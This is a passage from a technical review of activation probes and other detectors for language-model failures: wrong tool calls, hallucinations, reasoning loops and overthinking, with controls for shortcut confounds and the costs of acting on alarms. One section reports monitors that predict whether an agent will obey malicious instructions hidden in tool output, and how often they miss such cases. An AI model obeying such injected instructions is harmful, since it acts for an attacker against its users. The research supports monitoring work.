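Yeats and colleagues ran a broader study. They trained linear probes on the 14 models that made errors in fewer than 20% of their calls, using the activations at the last token of the finished call. The AUROC was above 0.80 for most models and layers, and about 0.06 higher on 70-billion-parameter models than on those with about 8 billion. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on the largest models and 50% to 60% on the smaller ones. At Llama-3.3-70B's error rate, 1,000 calls would include about 105 wrong ones. At that threshold, a typical probe for a model of that size would catch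 95 of them and raise about 300 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in four would be correct.

Part of the probes' AUROC may come from differences between programming languages. The 750 tasks include 150 with Java or JavaScript tools, which accounted for 54 of Llama-3.3-70B's 79 errors. A rule that ranked every Java call as most suspicious, then JavaScript, then Python, would have an AUROC of 0.78 without examining the call itself. But to catch 90% of the errors, this rule would have to flag about 73% of the correct calls, more than twice as many as the typical probe. The probes therefore seem to detect something beyond the language, but less than their AUROC suggests.

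Comparing each call with the tool list catches every invented tool and parameter name with no false alarms, so even a much better probe would be pointless for these errors.

### Predicting a wrong call before it begins

A system can also read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes any of the call. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a vector for each tool by averaging these activations over two or three example requests. The activations for a new request should be closest to the vector of the tool it needs. The model is more likely to choose the wrong tool when the top two similarities are nearly equal, such as a cosine similarity of 0.81 with the calendar tool and 0.80 with the notes tool.

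On four models, the size of this gap predicted wrong calls with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.78. On three of them, it was a better predictor than the model's confidence in its first token. Wu and colleagues also found that adding the difference between two tools' vectors to the activations switched the call to the second tool in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs they tested, depending on the model. But an encoder that processed only the request could identify the required tool about as well as the activations could, so much of what the vectors contain may be the topic of the request.

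In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained linear probes at the same position on three models that carried out multi-step office, banking and travel tasks. Under normal conditions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.70. The average entropy of the call's own tokens had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80, although none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Entropy has an advantage in this test because it uses the finished call. But a system can block a finished call before running it, so the probe's earlier reading has little practical benefit unless it is also more accurate.

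### Probes on code and citations

There is less evidence for code. *CoHalLo* (Jia, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to locate hallucinated lines, but the probe reads a separate detector model, such as CodeBERT, after the code is complete. The line it ranked as most suspicious was hallucinated in 43% of cases. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) uses the activations of the model that writes the code, but to predict whether the code as a whole is correct. Neither method specifically targets invented package names, and a probe for those would have to improve on a registry lookup to be useful.

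To detect invented citations, Chen and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each field of a citation on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.92. A probe trained on one field performed close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59), so a system would need one for each field. They fed the finished references back into the model with a label around every field, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would work while the model is writing. Obeso and colleagues' entity probe, whose training prompts included requests for citations, can run during generation.

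The field probes may also rely partly on surface wording. The probe for the year worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done little processing, and the one for authors scored at least 0.89 at every layer. A probe could reach such scores in part by learning which years and names tend to appear in false references. Comparing each probe with a classifier trained only on the field's text would show how much the activations add.

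## Do these detectors work on new tasks, or do they measure something else?

A probe learns whatever separates the failing examples from the healthy ones in its training data, which may not be the failure itself. Suppose all 100 failing answers in a data set have more than 200 words and all 100 healthy ones have fewer. A program that only counts words would separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But on a task that calls for long answers, it would flag nearly every answer, right or wrong.

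### Labels and prompts that create shortcuts

Answer length is a problem in tests of hallucination detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares detectors on three sets of factual questions and reports that simple answer-length statistics, such as the mean and standard deviation, often do as well as more complex methods, including semantic entropy.

One cause is how researchers labelled the answers. Many used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that match and R is the share of the reference's words that match, the score is 2PR/(P + R). With "Paris" as the reference, the answer "Paris" scores 1. "The capital of France is Paris" has P = 1/6 and R = 1, so it scores 0.29. At the usual threshold of 0.3, this correct answer is labelled a hallucination because it is too long. A detector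 that flags long answers will match the label.

Some detectors did much worse when GPT-4o-mini labelled the same answers by meaning. One of them, perplexity, measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for Mistral-7B on a set of real Google queries, but its average over the three sets hardly changed for Llama-3.1-8B. Human readers checked 200 answers, including many on which the two labelling methods disagreed, and confirmed 74% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's.

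The prompt can create a shortcut too. In four of the six collections tested in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these collections, a comparison of the words in the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using the model. A probe could rely on the same differences.

In the other two collections, the model writes its own answer. There, the word comparison was no better than chance, and most of the 22 detection methods were near chance. Two trained probes did better, reaching about 0.91 on one of them, HaluBench. One of these probes was SAPLMA, the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023. The probes evidently use more than the overlap between answers, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained and tested them on the same collection.

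### A detector that recognised the task

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested hallucination detectors on a different collection. They began with RAGTruth, whose three tasks are answering questions from passages, summarising news, and describing a business from data in JSON, a machine-readable format. ReDeEP, a leading detector on RAGTruth, was one of their main subjects. It measures how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its feed-forward networks change the prediction. The theory is that a model hallucinates when it relies on its memory instead of the text.

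A much simpler rule, flagging every business description and nothing else, did almost as well as ReDeEP, whose AUROC was 0.73. The published figures imply that 123 of 150 descriptions by Llama-2-7B in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries. The rule therefore catches 123 of the 226 responses with a hallucination (54%) and flags 27 of the 224 without one (12%). For a detector with only yes-or-no output, the AUROC is the average of the recall and the share of hallucination-free responses it doesn't flag, which here is (0.54 + 0.88)/2, or 0.71.

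The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The sparse-autoencoder classifier uses how strongly learned features activate instead of the raw activations. The last column shows results for detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | Questions only | Descriptions only | Summaries only | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
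| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Most detectors score higher on the three tasks together than on any one of them. The combined AUROC also compares responses from different tasks, such as a hallucinated description with a sound summary, and a detector can rank that pair correctly just by recognising the task. Tasks are easy to recognise from activations. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer perfectly distinguished prompts with JSON from the others.

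Every detector trained on RAGTruth was close to chance on SQuAD. The linear probe scored 0.50 there with Llama-3-8B and 0.51 with Phi-3.5-mini. With Llama-2-7B, the probe reached 0.69 after training on SQuAD itself, so the dataset wasn't simply too hard for it. Results were no better when Dubanowska and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. The linear probe scored 0.45, the random forest 0.48 and the sparse-autoencoder classifier 0.50.

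Transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks was also poor, with a few exceptions. SAPLMA reached 0.65 on descriptions after training on summaries, but only 0.53 after training on descriptions. Chance may explain this odd result, because the test set has just 27 healthy descriptions, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.12.

The near-chance scores may partly reflect thresholds that don't fit the new tasks. For the linear probe, the random forest and the sparse-autoencoder classifier, the published AUROCs match those computed from yes/no decisions instead of scores. Computed this way, a detector that flags everything gets exactly 0.5, even if its scores still rank hallucinated responses above healthy ones. The sparse-autoencoder classifier did flag everything in five of the six tests across RAGTruth tasks. Thresholds can't explain the results of SAPLMA and ReDeEP, whose AUROCs seem to come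 from scores. But ReDeEP also scored 0.52 on SQuAD when tuned for it, so poor transfer isn't the only reason it fails there.

The meaning of "hallucination" also changed between the collections. In RAGTruth, human annotators marked anything the source did not support. For SQuAD, Llama-3-70B compared each model's short answer with a reference answer. A detector that correctly learned the first definition might not do well on the second. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend narrower targets for this reason, but say their results don't rule out a detector that generalises.

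Other work on RAGTruth suggests that the task shortcut explains only part of what a well-trained probe detects. Rathmayr and colleagues' best observer probe had an AUROC of 0.894, which fell to 0.859 when they averaged it over the three tasks. On the same dataset, all 22 methods compared by Hussain and Kantarcioglu scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The amount of training data may explain the gap, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses in total, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090.

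### New prompts are a smaller change than new tasks

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *HACK*. They studied wrong answers to questions that the model can answer correctly. They asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each trivia question six times and kept the questions that each model got right every time. When they asked these questions again with different prompts, the models got between 4% and 14% of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

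The prompts fell into four groups: demands for truthfulness, different personas, descriptions of a weak student who only needed to pass a test, and imitations of ordinary requests. For each group, Simhi and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct answers and trained a linear probe on 70% of these answers, using the activations at the last token of each answer. They tested each probe on the other groups. In the main test, with Llama-3.1-8B, the probes did less than 5% worse on the new groups than probes trained on those groups.

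Of the questions that went wrong in either of two groups, only 29% to 47% went wrong in both, so the probe must detect something that different prompts have in common. This is unlikely to be familiarity with the subject, because the model knew the correct answer in every case.

Still, this test changes much less than the one by Dubanowska and colleagues.

| | Simhi and colleagues | Dubanowska and colleagues |
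|---|---|---|
| Model | same | same |
| Questions | same collection | different collection |
| Task | short trivia answers | passages, summaries and business data, then SQuAD questions |
| Label | exact match with the reference | human annotation, then a comparison by Llama-3-70B |
| What changes in the main test | wording of the instructions | task, topic, format and labelling method |
| Result | less than 5% worse | close to chance |

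The training and test data in the first design may also overlap. The same question appears in several groups, so a probe could be tested on a question it was trained on unless the split keeps all versions of a question together.

Two later studies fall between these extremes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes probes trained on two of three question-answering collections and tested on the third. Although the task stayed the same, neither a plain linear probe nor the new method transferred reliably. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) tests another common research shortcut, training on prepared pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The difference between the two groups' average activations separated the pairs with an AUROC of 0.943, but the same direction scored 0.477 on answers the model had written itself. The directions for prepared and generated answers were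 almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. Retraining a simple probe for a new setting takes relatively few examples, but someone has to label them first.

Some probes transfer much better. The entity probe of Obeso and colleagues, for example, kept nearly all its accuracy when moved from long answers to trivia. Its narrow target may help, because an invented name or date is much the same thing in an essay as in a short answer. Whether a whole response contains a hallucination depends on what the task allows the model to add.

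### What the question gives away

A detector that predicts an error before the model answers can use the question itself as a shortcut. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways this happens:

- The model may be good at science and poor at history, so the topic predicts the error.
- A question with two possible answers gives even a guessing model a 50% chance, so the type of question predicts the error.
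- The answer key may be incomplete. If it lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that says mathematics is marked wrong, and the probe learns that such questions tend to "fail".

Their question-only baseline measures how well these shortcuts alone predict whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. A text encoder with 22.7 million parameters converts each question to a vector, and a classifier makes the prediction from that vector. The encoder has no access to Llama's activations and is too small to store many of the facts. On six sets of questions, this baseline had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83.

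Seo and colleagues estimate how much the probe learns from the model by subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's. On ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, the probe scored 0.888 and the baseline 0.826, so only about 0.06 of the probe's score comes from information beyond the question. The estimate is rough because information from the question and from the model can overlap. A gain of 0.06 is also harder to achieve when the baseline is closer to 1.

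They then separated the training and test questions by topic and, for Mintaka, also removed questions with two possible answers. The table compares three methods on Llama-3-8B before and after these changes. The last column shows a confidence method that tells the model to answer in one word and averages its highest probabilities for the first token.

| Questions | Question text only | Probe | One-word confidence |
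|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, new topics and no two-way choices | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Explain (long answers), original | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The confidence method beat the probe on new topics in both sets of short questions. It has only two settings to learn, the number of probabilities to average and the threshold, so it has little room to overfit to particular topics. The probe was a three-layer neural network that received thousands of activation values. A plain linear probe might have overfitted less, but Seo and colleagues didn't include one in this comparison.

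The probe's lead over the question-only baseline on ParaRel grew from 0.06 to 0.13 on new topics. Activations therefore seem to carry information that the question doesn't, though less than the original score suggested. For long answers, the probe stayed ahead of the confidence method, probably because confidence in a one-word reply is weak evidence about an explanation of several sentences. The changes also altered which questions were in the test, so part of each difference could come from easier or harder topics, as the confidence method's improvement on ParaRel suggests.

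### Difficulty of the problem or failure of the attempt

The same objection applies to probes that try to predict early in a chain of thought whether it will succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) argues that these probes' scores often reflect how hard the problem is and contain little information about the particular attempt.

A small example shows how. A model solves an easy problem in three of four attempts and a hard one in one of four. A detector gives every attempt at the easy problem a score of 0.9 for likely success and every attempt at the hard one 0.2. It knows nothing about individual attempts. The four successes and four failures form 16 pairs:

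- In 9 pairs, the success is on the easy problem and the failure on the hard one, so the detector ranks them correctly.
- In 1 pair, it is the other way round, so the detector is wrong.
- In 6 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem and the scores are tied, which counts as half right.

The pooled AUROC is (9 + 3)/16, or 0.75. Within each problem, it is 0.5. Bulut expresses the general relationship as

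pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. Here that is 6/16, and the two AUROCs are 0.5 and 0.9. Many studies use only one attempt per problem. In that case λ is zero, and the score can't show whether the probe detects anything about the attempt.

Bulut estimated how high a score problem difficulty alone can produce, using 192,315 published solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. He predicted each solution's success from the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem, of which there was usually only one. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using any information from the solution itself. Published probes of reasoning success score between 0.79 and 0.95.

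To apply the within-problem test, Bulut used 128 maths problems with 256 solutions each by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A probe on the activations of the first four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to an earlier study's 0.84. When Bulut tested the same probe separately within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, the average AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed near chance at all ten positions up to token 512. The pooled score also dropped, to about 0.55 by token 32. The probe had apparently picked up traces of the question that faded as the model wrote.

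Another probe, trained after removing each problem's average activations, reached 0.556 within problems at token 32. So at this stage the activations contain, on average, very little information about the attempt. Most of it came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of these, failed solutions were four to six times shorter than successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning.

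In a separate test, Bulut applied a question-only baseline to two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B. The baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, simple text statistics and which model was answering, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens, such as entropy and changes in the activations, raised the AUROC to 0.85. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

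These experiments only cover whether small models solve math problems, and the detailed within-problem test is limited to the first 512 tokens, so later activations may still be informative. A prediction based on difficulty can be useful, for example to give hard problems a larger token budget, but it can't identify which of two attempts at the same problem has gone wrong.

Loop forecasts may reflect a problem's difficulty rather than an approaching loop, because some models loop far more on hard problems. This objection applies less to the early-warning evidence from De Negri and colleagues. On Apertus, their probe flagged tokens near the onset of a loop more often than earlier tokens, whereas a problem's difficulty stays the same throughout a response.

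### Which detectors have passed which controls

Each of these alternative explanations calls for a different control:

- **Length:** compare failing and healthy responses of similar length, or check how well length alone predicts failure.
- **Position:** compare tokens at similar positions.
- **Wording:** train a classifier on the text alone and measure what the activations add.
- **Difficulty:** use a question-only baseline, or compare attempts at the same problem.
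- **New sources:** train on one collection and test on another, with a different task if possible.
- **Second model:** repeat the whole procedure on another model, with a newly trained probe if necessary.

The table shows the results of these controls for the main detectors of loops and hallucinations, and for the related probe for overthinking. "Partly" means the result was mixed or the test addressed only part of the objection. A dash marks an open question, and "n/a" means the detector doesn't compare positions within a response.

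| Detector | Length | Position | Wording | Difficulty | New sources | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (loops) | — | — | — | — | passed | passed |
| Duan and colleagues (loops) | — | — | — | — | — | passed |
| De Negri and colleagues (loops) | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Wang and colleagues (overthinking) | passed | passed | passed | passed | — | — |
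| Obeso and colleagues (invented entities) | — | — | — | — | passed | passed |
| Rathmayr and colleagues (unsupported responses) | passed | n/a | partly | partly | partly | passed |
| Simhi and colleagues (errors despite knowledge) | partly | n/a | partly | partly | — | passed |
| SAPLMA (false statements and answers) | — | n/a | partly | partly | failed | passed |

A detector that works on new sets of questions still needs a control for simpler explanations. Xie and colleagues' classifier worked on several sets of questions, but repetitive passages come late in a response in all of them, so a probe that had learned only position would work on them too. Wang and colleagues ruled out most simple explanations for their overthinking probe's results by comparing nearby tokens in the same responses, but they tested it on only one set of maths problems and with one model's activations.

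The entries for De Negri and colleagues' probe are mixed because its warnings were weak on Mistral, length had an effect on Llama, and early alarms dropped on new sources. SAPLMA's wording result is mixed because it did well on HaluBench, where comparing words fails, but not on negated sentences. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the test statements reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

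A second model also matters because training can shape a model's activations so that an existing probe no longer detects the failure.

No loop detector in the table has a clear result from a within-problem test, although data for such a test exist. De Negri and colleagues generated ten responses to every prompt. For prompts where some responses looped and others didn't, researchers could compare the probe's scores at the same token position, before any loop had begun. Because the prompt and position would be identical, a higher score for the responses that later looped would have to come from what the model had written so far.

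## What happens when a system acts on an alarm?

When failures are rare, most alarms are false, so a system will usually intervene in text that was fine. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses loop. Duan and colleagues' loop forecast for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B caught 76% of loops and raised alarms on 28% of healthy responses, so it would raise about 15 correct alarms and 274 false ones. On Apertus, the text rule rep/ℓ found every loop with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, which would give 20 correct alarms and 49 false ones. These rates come from different models and test sets, so they can't be used to rank the two detectors. The forecast also comes before the repetition starts, while the text rule needs a couple of hundred tokens of repetition.

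### When acting is worth the cost

Intervening pays off on average if the gain from correct alarms exceeds the loss from false ones:

πRB > (1 − π)FC

Here π is the share of responses that fail, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. B is the benefit of intervening in a failing response, and C is the harm of intervening in one that isn't failing. With the numbers above, B has to be more than 18 times C for the forecast, but only about 2.5 times C for the text rule.

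Suppose stopping a loop saves 3,000 tokens and needlessly regenerating a healthy response wastes 1,000. Acting on the forecast would save about 46,000 tokens and waste 274,000. Acting on the text rule would save 60,000 and waste 49,000, a small net gain. If each false alarm wasted only 100 tokens, the forecast would also be worth acting on, since it would waste about 27,000.

A weak alarm can therefore still be useful if it triggers only a minor step, such as a second check. A larger model might read only the roughly 290 responses the forecast flagged. If it confirmed 90% of the real loops and 5% of the false alarms, about 14 real loops and 14 false alarms would remain, and half of the interventions would be justified. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic.

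Besides using tokens, an intervention can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The harm then depends on what the answer was for.

### Setting a threshold that holds

The calculation only works if the false-alarm rate during use is close to the rate measured beforehand. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested this on four prediction tasks, none of which involves loops. The monitors predicted whether an input was high-stakes, whether a model would refuse a request, whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent would fail its task. The table shows the results for monitors that combined activations with the visible text. Gao set each threshold on separate healthy examples to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%.

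| Prediction | AUROC | Caught at the 5% limit | Caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2% |
| Refusal | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Obeying hidden instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20% |
| Failure of a browser task | 0.871 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | — |

Another monitor for hidden instructions, which averaged the activations, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. None of the four tasks produced a valid alarm policy by Gao's criteria, although the activations clearly improved detection on the first two.

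A monitor gets many chances to raise a false alarm during a task. If each check has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a healthy task includes ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. The threshold therefore has to be set for the whole task, using the highest score from each healthy task, as De Negri and colleagues did for loops.

Setting the threshold also requires enough healthy examples. If the threshold is the highest score among m examples, the true false-alarm rate could exceed 5% if all m fell outside the top 5% of scores. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. The browser task had 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% limit, which requires 29. Ettifouri and colleagues calibrated their loop monitor on 62 healthy responses from MATH-500, three of which triggered an alarm. This gives little assurance, because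 the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

More calibration examples don't help if the healthy responses seen in use differ from them. This probably happened with the hidden instructions, where Gao had 100 calibration cases but a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced about twice that rate. False alarms can also be concentrated in one kind of task. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only the visible text raised alarms on under 3% of healthy cases overall, but on 14% of those involving the messaging tool Slack.

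Gao did not measure whether acting on the alarms helped. Gao cites other work in which letting a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 intervene reduced an agent's success rate.

### What the detectors cost to run

A probe that reads activations the model has already computed adds very little delay. On a 7-billion-parameter model, copying one layer's activations caused no measurable delay for a single request, and Gao measured a slowdown of 0.067% for eight simultaneous requests, not counting the time to run the probe. Wang and colleagues' ROM detector does more computation because it attends to the whole response so far, but it took only 0.30% to 0.42% of the time per token on Qwen3-8B, even after 16,000 tokens.

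The adapted probe of De Negri and colleagues needs a second pass through the layers below it. For a probe at layer 16 of 32, this would add about half the model's normal computation for every token, an estimate based only on the number of layers. Processing tokens in blocks would probably make the second pass faster but delay the alarm.

Comparing embeddings takes an extra encoder pass for every passage. Repeated sampling takes the most computation because every sample is a full response, but it can also improve the answer. In a test by Ettifouri and colleagues, taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 70.0% but used about five times as many tokens.

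### Cutting a loop and continuing

Xie and colleagues' system cuts off the response when the classifier detects repetition and adds a sentence in the model's voice: "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." The model then gets a new budget to finish, usually 4,000 tokens. The original limit was 32,000, so catching a loop early could save many tokens.

Each cell in the table gives the change in average length, followed by the change in accuracy in percentage points. The three models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1.

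| Model and temperature | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME25 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, 0 | −43%, +0.6 | −48%, +0.4 | — | −57%, −1.0 |
| Qwen-7B, 0 | −25%, +0.5 | −31%, −0.8 | — | −54%, −2.5 |
| Llama-8B, 0 | −25%, +0.1 | −34%, +1.2 | — | −39%, 0.0 |
| Qwen-1.5B, 0.6 | −19%, +0.5 | −9%, −1.2 | −17%, 0.0 | −27%, −0.5 |
| Qwen-7B, 0.6 | −3%, +0.2 | −11%, −0.4 | −20%, −1.7 | −14%, 0.0 |
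| Llama-8B, 0.6 | −1%, −0.1 | −7%, +0.2 | −4%, +0.4 | −6%, 0.0 |

The savings are large at temperature 0, where these models loop often, and mostly below 20% at the more usual 0.6. They also grow with the token limit, because a loop that would otherwise run to 32,000 tokens wastes many more than one that would stop at 8,000. The accuracy changes are small. The largest loss, 2.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, is five of 198 questions.

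A further test indicates how often the detector interrupts a response that was going well. When Xie and colleagues cut off the 7-billion-parameter model's responses at temperature 0.6 without letting it continue, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 89.8% to 78.2%. The model would have answered those questions correctly without the interruption, so at least 11% of the responses had an unnecessary alarm, though some may have contained real repetition that the model would have got past. Letting the model regenerate brought accuracy back to 89.7%. The unnecessary alarms did little harm because the model kept its earlier reasoning and needed only a short continuation to finish.

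Xie and colleagues report that some responses start looping again after they are cut and regenerated. They suggest repeating the procedure or forcing an answer when the budget runs out.

### Stopping after the answer is found

ROM makes a similar cut for overthinking, where the model keeps checking a correct answer it has already found. When its detector raises an alarm, the system goes back to the nearest sentence or line break, adds a cue for the final answer and lets the model write a brief conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested ROM on five models and five sets of questions. Responses became 28% to 77% shorter, and accuracy was at least as high as without ROM in 22 of the 25 combinations. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the average response to a GSM8K question fell from 1,969 tokens to 627. Total running time, including the detector and the rewritten endings, fell by 20% to 70% on the two models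 where they measured it.

They also tested whether the detector was needed, since any cut followed by a cue to answer might work. On two models, they cut the reasoning at fixed or random points, kept as much of it on average as ROM did, and added the same cue. Accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points with fixed cuts and by 7 to 20 points with random ones. Adding the cue to uncut reasoning changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.4 points. Much of ROM's success therefore comes from choosing where to stop. Xie and colleagues did not run this control for loops.

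Confidence was a poor substitute for the detector. Stopping Qwen3-8B when its average token confidence passed 0.98 lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 90% to 70%.

ROM also stops some responses too soon. Of 130 responses that were right at the first attempt, it cut off about 11% before the model had finished that attempt. Responses in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it are a harder case. An earlier version of the detector cut off 10 of 15 such responses before the correct solution was complete, and the final version cut off 2. The sample is small, but the difference shows how a detector trained mostly on easy successes can interrupt useful self-correction.

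### Going back and trying again

After an alarm, Ettifouri and colleagues' system goes back to an earlier point in the reasoning and has the model continue differently, instead of asking it for an answer. The system uses the last reset of the monitor's running sum to estimate where the trouble began, then goes back another 64 tokens. It deletes everything after that point and restores the model's stored computations and the monitor to their earlier state. The model then continues at temperature 0.6, with a mild repetition penalty and a block on the n-grams that looked suspicious. The system allows up to three retries.

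A 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 three times. With the system intervening, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.4%, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.5 to 2.8 points, and the model generated 5% more tokens. The system intervened in 339 of the 1,500 responses. It turned 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones. In the rest, about three-quarters of the 339, it didn't change whether the answer was correct. The number of responses that ran out of tokens rose from 2 to 18.

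On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the system intervened in only 69 of 1,500 responses, and accuracy went from 16.7% to 16.6%. Retrying may not help when the model can't solve the problem, but the monitor could also have missed the responses worth retrying.

One of the three MATH-500 runs included tests of the individual parts:

| Method | Accuracy | Responses with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.2% | — |
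| Full system | 56.2% | 107 |
| Monitor that measures only repetition | 56.0% | 35 |
| Going back, with no other change | 54.0% | 107 |
| Going back, with a repetition penalty | 52.2% | 107 |
| Going back, with n-gram blocking | 55.4% | 107 |
| Going back a fixed 1,024 tokens | 56.8% | 107 |

The differences are mostly too small to rank the methods, but going back alone evidently isn't enough, possibly because the model returns to much the same probabilities and makes the same choices again. The full monitor, which also measures confidence and entropy, intervened more often than the repetition-only version, but this led to only one more correct answer, at least in this test.

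### Agents that repeat their actions

An agent that edits files or runs commands is harder to rescue, because deleting text doesn't undo an action. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* describes an informal study that tested two interventions that change how an agent continues. In that study, the entropy of an agent's actions, calculated from its token probabilities, began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started repeating itself.

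The detector compares the entropy of the agent's recent actions with the entropy of actions from runs that did not loop. It uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which pairs each recent value with each value from the other runs and counts how often the recent one is lower. If this happens far more often than chance would explain, the detector raises an alarm. One intervention then raises the temperature to make the agent's next actions more varied. The other replaces the agent's long history with a summary, which removes most of the repeated text from the input.

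| Model | Loop rate, no intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Most loops persisted under both interventions. Raising the temperature prevented more loops than summaries did, but Duan, Shieh and colleagues prefer summaries because these better preserved task success in strong models. The loop rate alone isn't enough to choose between the two, because an agent that stops repeating a command may just try other useless ones.

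### Penalties that act without an alarm

Repetition penalties need no detector or alarm threshold because they act on every response, but this means they also interfere with all the healthy ones. The standard version divides a token's score by the penalty if the token has already appeared and its score is positive. Suppose a program needs `writeln!` again, with a score of 10, and the nearest alternative is the nonexistent `writable!`, with a score of 8. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the score of `writeln!` to 8.7, which is still higher than 8, but a penalty of 1.30 lowers it to 7.7, so `writable!` ranks first.

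The scores are made up, but Lazaridis and colleagues saw the same outcome when they had Gemma 4 E4B write Rust programs at these two settings. The 31-billion-parameter model may have avoided such inventions because it scored the correct names further above the alternatives.

Even a mild penalty can replace one failure with another. In 48 long runs of the 31-billion-parameter model on difficult lists, a penalty of 1.15 reduced verbatim loops from 24 to 4. But soft loops rose from 2 to 9 and endless self-correction from 6 to 17, so only two more runs finished normally. The 26-billion-parameter model benefited more, finishing 29 runs instead of 14.

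Xie and colleagues measured how penalizing repeated tokens affects reasoning. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more with each occurrence. The frequency penalty lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%. Mathematics constantly reuses the same digits and symbols, so the penalty builds up on tokens the model needs. The standard repetition penalty lowered accuracy to 87.2% and the presence penalty to 89.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, the repetition and presence penalties both raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points.

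### Penalising only the continuation of a repeat

The DRY sampler avoids much of this harm by penalising a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. Several popular programs for running open models include it. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first controlled evaluation of the sampler, which Weidmann invented.

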